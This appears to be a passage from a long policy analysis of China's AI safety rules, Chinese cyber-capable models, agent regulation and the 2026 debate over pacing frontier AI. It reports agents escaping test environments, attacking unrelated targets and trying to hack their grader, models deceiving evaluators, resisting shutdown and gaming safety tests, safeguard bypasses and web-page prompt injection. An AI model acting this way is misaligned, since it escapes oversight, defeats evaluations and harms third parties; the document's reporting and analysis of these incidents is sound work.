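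The timing supports Lee, since Trump and Xi agreed to start government talks on AI about five weeks after Anthropic's announcement. But Lee's wording is cautious, and the public evidence comes mostly from analysts. A statement from a Chinese negotiator that Mythos was the reason for the talks would be stronger evidence. Lee also expected Beijing to combine new rules with faster development of AI agents, so talks would not mean that China had stopped trying to build an equivalent to Mythos.

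Some analysts wanted to go further. In April, Zhang and a co-author called for diplomacy between the United States, China and other countries on the risks of models like Mythos. Paul Triolo, also writing for DigiChina, suggested that Washington consider bringing China under a "protective umbrella" for defensive uses. Triolo saw little sense in leaving such a large country out of efforts to protect critical infrastructure.

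This proposal would address the Chinese complaint directly, but Jervis's second condition poses a problem, because a Chinese company with access to Mythos could look for flaws in American systems as easily as in its own. It would be safer for Glasswing's members to tell Chinese companies about flaws without giving them the model, though Americans would still have to trust the companies to repair the flaws and not pass them to Chinese intelligence. The American order of June pushed in the opposite direction.

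### Building an equivalent

Jie Tang, the Tsinghua University professor who founded Z.ai, predicted in June that a Chinese model of the Mythos class would arrive before 2027. The first strong candidate was Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July. AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested it together. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average in the simulated attack on a corporate network, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In a test of writing exploits for the Chrome browser's code engine, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target in 41 tasks, but the best American models did so in about half.

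Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came much closer in August. Anthropic found that it produced working attacks in 12 percent of attempts, compared with 14 percent for Mythos, The Straits Times reported in *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. eWeek reported a wider gap on the same Chrome exercise, where GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 percent and Mythos 5, a successor to the April preview, scored 78 percent. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent agency, put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the leading American systems.

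Chinese models did best in a November test of how well AI finds software flaws. The Israeli company A Security planted flaws in web applications it had built for the test, so that no model could have seen them in training. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 percent of them in every run, more than any tested model from Google, OpenAI or xAI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. A Security did not test Mythos.

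Tang's prediction was therefore roughly right measured against April's Mythos, but American developers had advanced further by then. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 could complete 3 of 13 complex attack scenarios, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a similar test.

### Safeguards on the Chinese models

Chinese developers released several of these models as open weights, which makes safeguards harder to enforce. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks for more safety testing, warned organizations about flaws the model had found, and said it would limit the most sensitive functions to approved security partners. These precautions were an investment in safety, but they left large gaps. GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's offensive tasks, and Anthropic found that fairly simple techniques could bypass the model's safeguards.

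Moonshot, which announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, tried to make the model itself less dangerous by removing material about hacking from its training data while keeping its general programming skills. The model scored 81 percent on the company's own hacking test, while a similar version without the precautions scored 90.5 percent, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. It still did better than its predecessor, so the filtering slowed the growth of its hacking ability without reversing it. Users can get around a refusal more easily than they can restore missing knowledge.

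By November other companies had taken similar steps. Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before release, and Alibaba withheld the weights of its newest flagship Qwen model, according to Ding and Anderson in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. Alibaba's decision is the closest to Anthropic's approach because it lets the company watch for misuse and cut off customers, though Alibaba may also have wanted to protect a valuable product.

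Ding and Anderson connect these steps to the government's draft export controls, but the draft cannot fully explain them. Moonshot announced its model about a week after the draft appeared, and filtering the data and training the model must have taken much longer. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* notes that Reuters had reported in July that regulators were considering limits on foreign access to the best Chinese models, so the company may have seen the rules coming. Moonshot said it acted because it did not want to release open weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Developers also had evidence of misuse, since the security company CrowdStrike said in October that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organizations in 14 countries.

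Matt Sheehan said in ChinaTalk's podcast *China's Mythos Moment* that Chinese AI developers already have to run and submit a battery of tests, and that the overwhelming majority of this work concerns political and social content. He thinks Beijing could extend the system to AI-enabled cyberattacks about as smoothly as any country could, once its leaders consider them as serious a threat as political and social content.

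## China's AI safety rules and what developers must test

Every company that offers a chatbot to the public in mainland China has to pay for content control, because the regulator requires proof before launch that the answers are acceptable. Matt Sheehan has remarked that most compulsory testing concerns political and social content. This follows from the rules, which require much less testing for hacking, biological weapons or loss of control, though Chinese officials now write about all three.

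### The 2023 measures and the filing

The legal basis for the tests is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023. The measures require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion or separatism. A service that can shape public opinion or mobilize people, which in practice includes any general-purpose chatbot, also needs a security assessment and a filing with the CAC. The measures do not cover models that a company uses only internally.

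China still has no general AI law. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* calls the approach "small-incision" legislation, in which regulators write a narrow rule for each new technology or use and rely on existing cybersecurity, data and privacy laws for the rest. Even a narrow rule can delay an industry's products. In 2023 Chinese companies held back their chatbots for months while the CAC finished the rules, then released several major products once they took effect, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report in Hong Kong's The Standard.

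The pass marks are set by a national standard, not by the measures themselves. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which CSET translated as *Basic Safety Requirements*, took effect on 1 November 2025. Its number, GB/T 45654, marks it as a recommended standard, so a company does not break the law merely by departing from it. But the drafters wrote it to support filing, and a company that ignored it would probably have trouble getting its chatbot approved. The drafters included Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, DeepSeek and a research institute of the police ministry, but not the Ministry of State Security.

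A company preparing to file follows the standard in roughly this order. It samples each source of training data and must leave out any source with more than 5 percent "illegal and unhealthy" material. It filters the rest, trains the model with safe output as one of the main measures of quality, and checks for software flaws and backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave). Then it builds a library of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords and several banks of test questions, runs the tests, and files with the CAC. After launch, it must update the keywords every week and the questions every month, employ enough monitoring staff for the size of the service, and reassess the model after important updates.

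### The classes of risk and the pass marks

The standard divides 31 types of risk into five classes. The table lists them in the standard's order, with the minimum number of test questions a company must prepare.

| Class of risk | Types of risk | Questions per type | Questions per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content that violates core socialist values | 8 | 50 | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 50 | 450 |
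| Commercial violations | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | 20 | 140 |
| Failure to meet the needs of sensitive services | 2 | 20 | 40 |

The class on core socialist values covers subversion, harm to national security or the national image, separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence, pornography, harmful falsehoods, and anything else the law prohibits. The discrimination class includes bias by region and occupation as well as ethnicity and gender. The commercial class includes copyright and trade secrets, and the class on other people's rights includes privacy and reputation. The last class covers wrong or useless answers in fields like medicine, finance and critical infrastructure.

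These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, but the bank must have at least 2,000, so the company decides how to distribute the other 870. Testers draw at least 1,000 questions and check the answers by hand, then draw at least 1,000 and check the answers with software. In each check, at least 90 percent of the answers must be free of all 31 types of risk.

A separate test measures refusals. The company prepares at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, all based on the classes for core socialist values and discrimination, and at least 500 that it should answer. Testers draw at least 300 questions from each set. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse and at most 5 percent of those it should answer. The questions it should answer include ones about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a developer can't pass by training the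 model to refuse all questions about China.

The test is less political than its reputation, judging by the number of questions. Only three of the 31 types (subversion, harm to national security or image, and separatism) are plainly political, and they account for 150 of the 1,130 required questions. Sheehan's broader phrase, "political and social", is more accurate, because the classes for core socialist values and discrimination together account for 850 questions, or three quarters. The refusal test also covers these two classes, with a higher pass mark.

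None of the 31 types is about hacking, biological weapons or a model that disobeys its operators. A test question about bomb-making might fall under terrorism, but the standard doesn't require developers to include one. The drafters worked from the February 2024 document in which the standards committee warned about models that deceive people or copy themselves, but the requirements leave that warning out.

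### A model going through the test

Suppose a company wants to launch a chatbot in Chinese and English. It samples a web forum as a possible source of training data and finds that 6 percent of the posts are illegal or unhealthy, so it cannot use the forum. After filtering the other sources, it samples 4,000 passages and checks them by hand. It finds 3,880 acceptable, or 97 percent, which is above the 96 percent the standard requires. It also checks a tenth of the data with software, and the data meet the stricter 98 percent requirement for that check.

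The company then tests the model's answers. Human reviewers find 930 of 1,000 answers acceptable, and the software accepts 915 of another 1,000, so both results are above 90 percent. The model also refuses 291 of 300 forbidden questions, or 97 percent. But it fails because it refuses 24 of 300 permitted questions, including some harmless ones about Chinese history. That is 8 percent, above the limit of 5 percent.

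The developers retrain the model to be more forthcoming. It now refuses only 12 permitted questions, but the number of forbidden questions it refuses falls to 282, three short of the required 285, so it fails again. The company has to train the model to tell the two kinds of question apart, which takes more skill than making it more cautious or more talkative overall.

The 90 percent pass mark is less strict because it applies to all the answers together. If commercial questions make up 5 percent of the sample, a model could get every one of them wrong and still pass. A separate pass mark for each class of question would prevent this.

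### Labels, the Cybersecurity Law and the governance frameworks

China's labelling rules are more binding. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity technology—Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025), a mandatory standard in force since 1 September 2025, requires providers to put visible labels on synthetic content and hidden ones in the file's data. This should help people recognize such content when it comes from companies that obey the law. It does little against the foreign forgers the Ministry of State Security warns about, who have an incentive to remove the labels or use tools that never add them.

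The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, mentions AI for the first time. The new clause supports AI research and calls for better risk monitoring and oversight, but it gives developers no new duties, as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* points out.

The most severe risks appear instead in the AI Safety Governance Framework, which a standards committee known as TC260 writes under the CAC's guidance. *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) says that future AI might obtain resources on its own, replicate itself and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. Version 2.0 (September 2025) adds that a sudden leap in intelligence might come first. It also introduces the principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". The Standard cites an expert commentary on the CAC's website that says the principle is meant to guard against threats to human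 survival.

TC260 said it updated the framework because AI had advanced "beyond expectation", according to Jiang (2025) in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*. The update covered the misuse of AI to help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and the risk that criminals would adapt open models. *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, by SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, describes a new scale of five risk levels, from low to "extremely serious". A system's level depends on how intelligent it is, what people use it for, and how widely they use it.

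The framework is not binding, so it does not require developers to run any tests. It does tell them what officials worry about. Carnegie Endowment (2025) treats it as a guide to how China's AI policy community thinks, and perhaps a preview of future standards.

The CAC and TC260 released version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026. It addresses AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar, said in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that the new version, like earlier ones, is not mandatory but gives regulators a benchmark. The CAC's own data and technology center helped write it, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

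According to the South Korean outlet OhmyNews, Version 3.0 discusses real cases of models that deceived their evaluators or refused to shut down. It recommends several steps, most of which an engineer could put into practice: giving each agent its own identity and as few permissions as possible, requiring a person to approve risky actions, and canceling the agent's credentials when its work ends.

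Version 3.0 also lists cognitive warfare among the risks of AI, and it classifies supply cuts caused by other countries' export controls as a safety risk inherent in the technology. A company that replaced American chips with Chinese ones could therefore count the cost as spending on *anquan*, even though the switch would not make any model less dangerous. Chen Yixin's September article mixes the same concerns, but it probably did not influence the framework, which 26 organizations had presumably been drafting for months.

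### New rules for agents in 2026

The popularity of OpenClaw, an AI agent nicknamed the "lobster", gave Chinese officials a practical reason to regulate agents. In March 2026, China's cybersecurity emergency team warned that instructions hidden in web pages could trick OpenClaw into leaking data. A week later, the Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", which emphasized a different danger, that OpenClaw could spread misinformation. The manual received more than a million views on the social network RedNote, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.

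On 8 May, the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued a policy on AI agents. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* considers it the first Chinese policy to treat agents as a separate subject. The policy names "operational loss of control" as a security risk. Developers are to improve their ability to detect, intervene in, block and recover from improper behavior by agents, and users are to keep the final say over decisions. Further rules on AI ethics, agents and human-like companions followed in July. In *China's new AI rules*, the lawyer Sarah Zhao sees them as a shift from broad principles to operational rules.

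TC260 had already made agents one of its six priorities for AI safety standards in 2026. Its report on agents deals mainly with ordinary failures such as data leaks and unauthorized use of tools, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. But it also proposes limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to step in, and recommends eight new standards.

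China has also started drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety. Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, told Reuters that it would be the first of its kind in the world. Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, said on 1 September that the regulator was alarmed by frontier models that escape their test environments and attack real systems. American models had done this over the summer. The Ministry of State Security's framing does little to explain this concern, since the danger Wang described can arise without a hostile foreign actor.

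### What developers publish

The American research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. Only 31 models had a published safety result of their own, and only nine had one by the day of release. No major Chinese developer had published tests of a frontier text model covering all three of cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks.

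These percentages probably make recent practice look worse than it is, because they include years of old and minor models. SemiAnalysis gives no comparable American figure, and companies may have run tests without publishing them. They must have tested their public chatbots to file them with regulators. The absence of a full set of dangerous-capability tests is stronger evidence, because it doesn't depend on how many small models a company has released.

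In December 2024 Chinese companies signed a set of safety commitments, and in July 2025 a state-affiliated institute, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), presented an expanded version that mentions frontier risks. The technology site ITHome reported that CAICT would follow with disclosures and tests. Yet *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says that no leading Chinese company had published a safety policy, and that DeepSeek had released the weights of its V3.2 model without any documented safety testing.

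Some signs of change appeared in 2026. When Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for more safety work, Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said that, to the best of his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as a reason for such a delay before (eWeek). But Z.ai was only delaying the release, and it acknowledged that it could not control how people modified the model once the weights were public, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). By October, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had created a new safety department, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*.

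DeepSeek paid Concordia AI for an outside evaluation, *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which came out on 26 November. Concordia designed and ran the tests, DeepSeek had no right to change or veto the findings, and the two agreed on the fee beforehand. These are sensible protections, although DeepSeek still chose its examiner. "0813" is probably the date of the model, in which case the public waited more than three months for the results. The assessment is better evidence of safety investment than a signed promise, but it covers only one model from one company.

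Chinese companies say less about accidents. *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, by Alex Colville, now an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, examines the companies' technical papers. The papers describe agents that used network access their test environments had left open, and some that crashed internal systems. None describes an agent breaking out of a properly secured environment. Such breakouts may still happen, since British testers found in August that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had got around the testers' controls. Rules from 2025 require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but not to the public.

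Colville also found that Z.ai had removed its public ledger of software flaws from its website and now says there that future findings will go through state databases. Foreign users of the same software can no longer count on Z.ai to tell them about the flaws directly.

### Research papers and outside tests

Safety research in China has grown quickly. In *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), Concordia AI counted nearly 15 Chinese papers a month on frontier safety over six months. The count was about 36 in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). This nearly fourfold increase in two years is too large to dismiss, even though a single month can be unusual and AI research of every kind was growing. The paper counts reveal little about what companies spend, however, because most of the research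 groups work at universities and nobody has good figures for their funding.

Test results for the models are less encouraging. In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that Chinese and foreign models' safeguards against misuse were improving, but their safety against loss of control was stagnating. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. A higher risk index can mean only that a model has become more capable, but a more capable model needs stronger safeguards to stay as safe.

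CAICT also runs tests, but it invites companies to register, so a company that expects a bad result can stay away, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. A state-affiliated think tank, probably CAICT, found in late 2025 that most coding models lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks. It gave loss of control only medium-to-low priority because it considered the danger unlikely in the near term, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. By September 2026, the CAC was asking for "particular vigilance" about models that escape their test environments, apparently because of incidents that summer.

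### Does political testing crowd out other safety work?

China Media Project argues that the Party's political goals constrain Chinese companies and scientists, and that parts of what the state calls AI safety are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". The second point is hard to dispute. CSET, which translated a draft standard on training data (*Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*), notes that "safety" in the standard includes censoring criticism of Party rule. But political censorship can be bad without taking money or staff away from work on severe risks.

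The filing test itself appears to cost too little to displace much other safety testing. A few reviewers can mark 1,000 answers in days. Sorting training data, updating keywords and monitoring users cost more, and would burden a start-up more than Alibaba. But spending on questions about separatism is unlikely to leave Alibaba without money for biological or cyber tests. Researchers have no company budgets to check this against.

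It is more plausible that the official test draws attention away from other risks. A manager whose model has passed can say that the company has dealt with *anquan*, and an official can say the same about the industry. The CAC's background is in online content, so its staff are probably better at judging an answer about Xinjiang than at judging whether a model could help someone design a virus.

The growth in papers counts only slightly against the crowding-out claim, since university researchers do not run the filing tests. The lack of a legal requirement explains more than crowding out does. SemiAnalysis points out that China's binding rules mainly govern applications and their effects on users, and do not require developers to assess risks based on a model's capabilities. But the lack of a requirement can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their agents'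 break-ins despite weak legal oversight, as Colville notes. Competition, secrecy and company culture must also matter.

Some of the work developers do to control content may also improve safety, because they train a model to refuse political questions with much the same methods they use to make it refuse requests for malicious code. That might be one reason safeguards against misuse have improved faster than safety against loss of control, since preventing a model from evading its operators is a different problem. This is only a guess, because Concordia's finding is not limited to models that went through the Chinese filing process.

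### Using the filing system for other risks

*Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk* is more hopeful about the same system, arguing that the Chinese government already has the tools to make companies adopt frontier safety policies. In these policies, a developer states which dangerous abilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Sheehan similarly thinks Beijing could extend its tests to cyberattacks.

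If China's leaders decided to require that every new model be tested for help with biological weapons, they would already have the legal means to do it. The Cyberspace Administration of China knows who the developers are and can keep a product off the market, as it did in effect in 2023. Chinese drafters also took less than two years to turn a vague duty to uphold core socialist values into numbered categories and pass marks. American federal officials have no comparable filing system for public chatbots.

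The test would need much more work to cover dangerous capabilities. Its question-and-answer format and 90 percent pass mark are reasonable when the worst result is an offensive sentence, but not when a model could give instructions for making a pathogen, since one success may be enough to cause serious harm. Tests for dangerous capabilities also need specialists, realistic computer networks, a lot of computing power and a determined effort to bring out the model's full capabilities. Chen's proposed supervision platform might eventually provide some of this.

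The timing of the check is another problem. A company files when it offers a service to the Chinese public, but an agent can escape months earlier, during training or internal testing. A company can also publish a model's weights for foreign users who never use the Chinese service. A check meant to prevent severe accidents would have to come before training, internal testing and the release of weights.

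Models are also getting better at noticing tests. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports that Chinese models had almost none of this ability a few months earlier but were close to American levels by June. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for example, wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test could pass the filing and then act differently with real users.

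The mandatory standard for agents will be the best evidence of whether Beijing intends to use its system this way. It could make testing for loss of control compulsory by requiring developers to show, before release, that they can stop an agent that is trying to avoid being stopped, and to let outside testers check. But the drafters could instead require only identity numbers, permissions and activity logs, which companies can supply without testing whether the agent would resist.

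## The 2026 proposal to slow AI development and the effect of racing on safety

Safety tests take time, and a developer that fears a rival has a reason to cut them short. The strength of that reason should depend on how far ahead the developer is and how much it fears the rival's success. A mathematical model from 2013 connects these quantities and helps to explain the dispute that began in September 2026, when the head of Anthropic asked the AI industry to slow down.

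### The racing model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first truly powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

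Each team values a safe AI of its own at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe AI at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are only two teams, and each knows the other's capability. Call the leader's advantage Δ (delta). If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ. Overtaking is therefore worth about s − Δ to the follower, because that is its chance of ending up with a safe AI of its own. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The follower will hold back as long as

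s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), or, after rearranging, s ≤ Δ/e.

A leader that wants to be as safe as it can without losing the race will choose s = Δ/e. If Δ is at least as large as e, it can be completely safe without losing. This matches the paper's result when everyone knows everyone else's capability. The table shows what happens when the leader's advantage is 0.2.

| Enmity (e) | Leader's safety (s) | Chance of disaster | Value to the follower of holding back |
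|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.3 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% | 0.8 |

The lead is the same in every row, and only the enmity (e) differs. Speeches do not improve a team's technical ability, but they can raise e by persuading people that a rival's victory would be a catastrophe. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's remark that there is "no day after tomorrow" if China wins amounts to saying that e is 1.

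The model assumes that all teams are equally hostile, but in this derivation it is the follower's hostility that limits the leader. If the United States is ahead, the safety of its AI depends on how much people in China fear an American victory. American talk of dominance could then make American AI more dangerous, even if American developers ignored it, by giving Chinese developers a stronger reason to take risks to catch up.

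A longer lead also makes the leader safer, but the way a country gets that lead may raise enmity. Suppose enmity (e) is 0.4 and the leader doubles its advantage to 0.4 by denying the follower computer chips. If the follower's enmity stays the same, the leader can be completely safe, and the follower is better off too, because the value it gets from holding back rises from 0.3 to 0.6. But if the denial also doubles the follower's enmity to 0.8, the leader is no safer than before and the follower's value from holding back falls to 0.1.

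Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information can make the race more dangerous. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1, their formulas give a 50 percent chance of disaster if neither team knows either capability, and 67 percent if both teams know both. A leader that knows a rival is close behind takes more risks. This complicates the case for making AI companies more transparent, though a company can let outsiders check its precautions without revealing how far ahead it is.

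Nobody can measure e, so the numbers are only illustrations, and several of the model's assumptions are false. It has a single race with a single winner, while real companies release one model after another and any of them can have a serious accident. It treats precautions as pure delay, although customers often prefer a more reliable product. It also assumes that the follower's capability is independent of the leader's, but Chinese companies learn a great deal from American models. The leader in the model takes as many precautions as it can without losing the race, whereas a real company might use its lead to make more profit or get further ahead.

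### Amodei's essay of 12 September

In late July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter asking governments to "pace" the development of the most advanced models. Amodei (2026) adopted the word in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that companies must slow the rate at which they make their models more capable so that work on preventing harm can keep up.

Two developments had changed Amodei's mind. The first was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. He thought it had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. The second was an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. The agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar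 faults could take over the entire internet through a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

He did not ask companies to stop training models. His plan has three steps, which they need not take strictly in order:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, the same kind of access as an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
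2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei noted that some of this would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei thought that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, because current models give researchers so much to learn from. He wrote that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when studying the alignment of weak models was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, he gave Congress a different reason that year, testifying that a pause in American development would only hand power to adversaries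 with different values.

The same fear limited how far Amodei proposed to slow down in his 2026 essay. He wrote that pacing by democracies will be "limited by the lead that US companies have over authoritarian regimes", chiefly China's, because Chinese projects would pull ahead if the democracies slowed by more than that (quoted by Zilan Qian of the research organization GovAI in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*). To make the lead as large as possible, he supported restrictions on sending advanced chips to China, better protection against the theft of models, and measures against unauthorized distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*).

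This condition corresponds to the first row of the table, where e is 1 and s equals Δ, so the leader can slow down for safety by at most its lead. If Chinese leaders feared an American victory less than this condition assumes, the United States could slow down by more than its lead, because China would not think overtaking worth the extra danger. Amodei may be right to plan for the worst case, but his description of the rivalry could also help bring that case about.

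### Support from rivals, refusal from Trump

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that companies needed to control the pace of frontier AI development and said OpenAI had been discussing it for weeks. He promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, endorsed the essay but doubted that research would slow, and suggested that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

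Altman made the only firm promise among these responses, and it concerned evaluators, not speed. Musk's suggestion would do little about the dangers that worried Amodei most, because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in a test, not serving customers. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier companies are supposed to pace, so even those that wanted to go further would have trouble agreeing on terms.

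Donald Trump rejected the idea within days. He said the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). The Associated Press reported that on 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax". According to ChinaTalk's summary, he viewed the slowdown campaign as a "conspiracy".

In these remarks, Trump made two separate objections to slowing down. The first, that the danger is a hoax, would apply even if the US had no rival. Only the second, that winning is everything, depends on framing AI development as a race, and it gives a reason to continue even when the danger is real. Because he made both, it is hard to say whether a calmer view of China would have changed his answer, though it would have removed the second objection.

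### Beijing's replies

Chinese officials and state media rejected the proposal too. The Foreign Ministry complained about "threat narratives" that week. Alberto reports that *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies" and to exclude the country from global governance. Alberto also says Xi Jinping called it a "Cold War playbook", but this is doubtful because the phrase sounds much more like a state newspaper. *China Daily* called the proposal a "self-serving bid for profit", according to Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*.

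*Global Times* was partly right. Amodei openly wanted to preserve the American lead and restrict China's access to chips. The claim about excluding China from governance is weaker, because his third step was to seek agreement with governments like China's. The charge of self-interest is hard to prove or dismiss. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and large companies can often bear the cost of regulation better than small ones. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the video start-up Argil, later made a similar accusation from within the industry, saying the plan would let established companies write the rules and shut out competitors (Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026)).

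Kendra Schaefer, who heads technology policy research at the consultancy Trivium China, thinks that Beijing takes AI risk seriously but will not accept that China's own progress is the problem. The racing model supports a similar reading. Amodei was offering a follower the prospect of a more careful leader that would stay ahead. This offer has no value to a government with an enmity of 1, which considers the leader's safe success as bad as a disaster. A less hostile government would gain something from the offer, and might then want to know how the leader planned to use its position.

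Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese company DeepSeek, wrote on his personal blog that letting Anthropic control the most advanced AI would be as serious as letting Hitler get the atomic bomb before the Allies, according to ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*. Liu writes the low-level programs that make models run efficiently on chips, and he expected AI to match him at this within a year. He kept working because other companies would build the same systems without him, and wrote that he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race".

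ChinaTalk reports that online comments were overwhelmingly supportive and that large Chinese media outlets covered the post sympathetically. It links the hostility to Amodei's harsh statements about the Chinese system. The link is plausible, but one employee and his sympathizers are not a representative sample of Chinese engineers. Liu also gave other reasons, including a belief that everyone should have cheap access to the best AI. He described being trapped in a race between companies, which could happen even if all of them were Chinese.

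There is little experimental evidence, though it would be better than anecdotes. In a letter to The Straits Times, the policy adviser Lorenzo Falcucci objected that Amodei had called China "authoritarian", a "grave danger" and "militarily existential" while hoping to negotiate with it. Falcucci cited an unnamed study which found that describing adversaries negatively makes the public more resistant to cooperating with them against common threats (Falcucci, in *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*). He acknowledged that the study examined public opinion, not leaders' decisions. In a closer test, researchers would give Americans and Chinese the same facts about AI accidents, describe the competition as a race to only half of them, and then ask how much delay for safety they would accept.

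### Whether a slower United States would lose its lead

Both Amodei's condition and Trump's refusal assume that China would keep its pace if American companies slowed down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* questions this. It estimates that Chinese models are about six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if Chinese companies could not follow the Americans so closely. According to the article, Chinese companies benefit from following because they can train on American models' answers, buy the same specialized training data at a lower price, and copy methods that others have already proved.

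Suppose a Chinese company gains six months of progress by following the Americans in this way. If American companies then held each new model back for another six months, the Chinese company would wait six months longer to learn from it, so the gap might hardly change. A limit on American computing power would shrink the lead more, but perhaps less than people expect, because each step of improvement needs several times as much computing power as the one before. If every step took ten times as much, a company that gave up half its computing power would fall back by less than a third of a step.

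This reasoning is strongest for delayed releases. But as the article notes, delaying a release does not slow the growth of capabilities, so it would not be pacing in Amodei's sense. A delay would also help less if Chinese spies stole unreleased models or if methods leaked in other ways. A limit on using AI to do AI research is harder to assess, because research done by AI may now be the main source of American progress. Still, the article makes a good case that the lead shrinks by less than the length of a slowdown.

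Americans draw opposite conclusions from the same US lead over China in AI. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* estimates the lead at about six and a half months, although the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power. It argues that China could not keep up without American help. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said the United States was only six to nine months ahead, "so really, every month counts".

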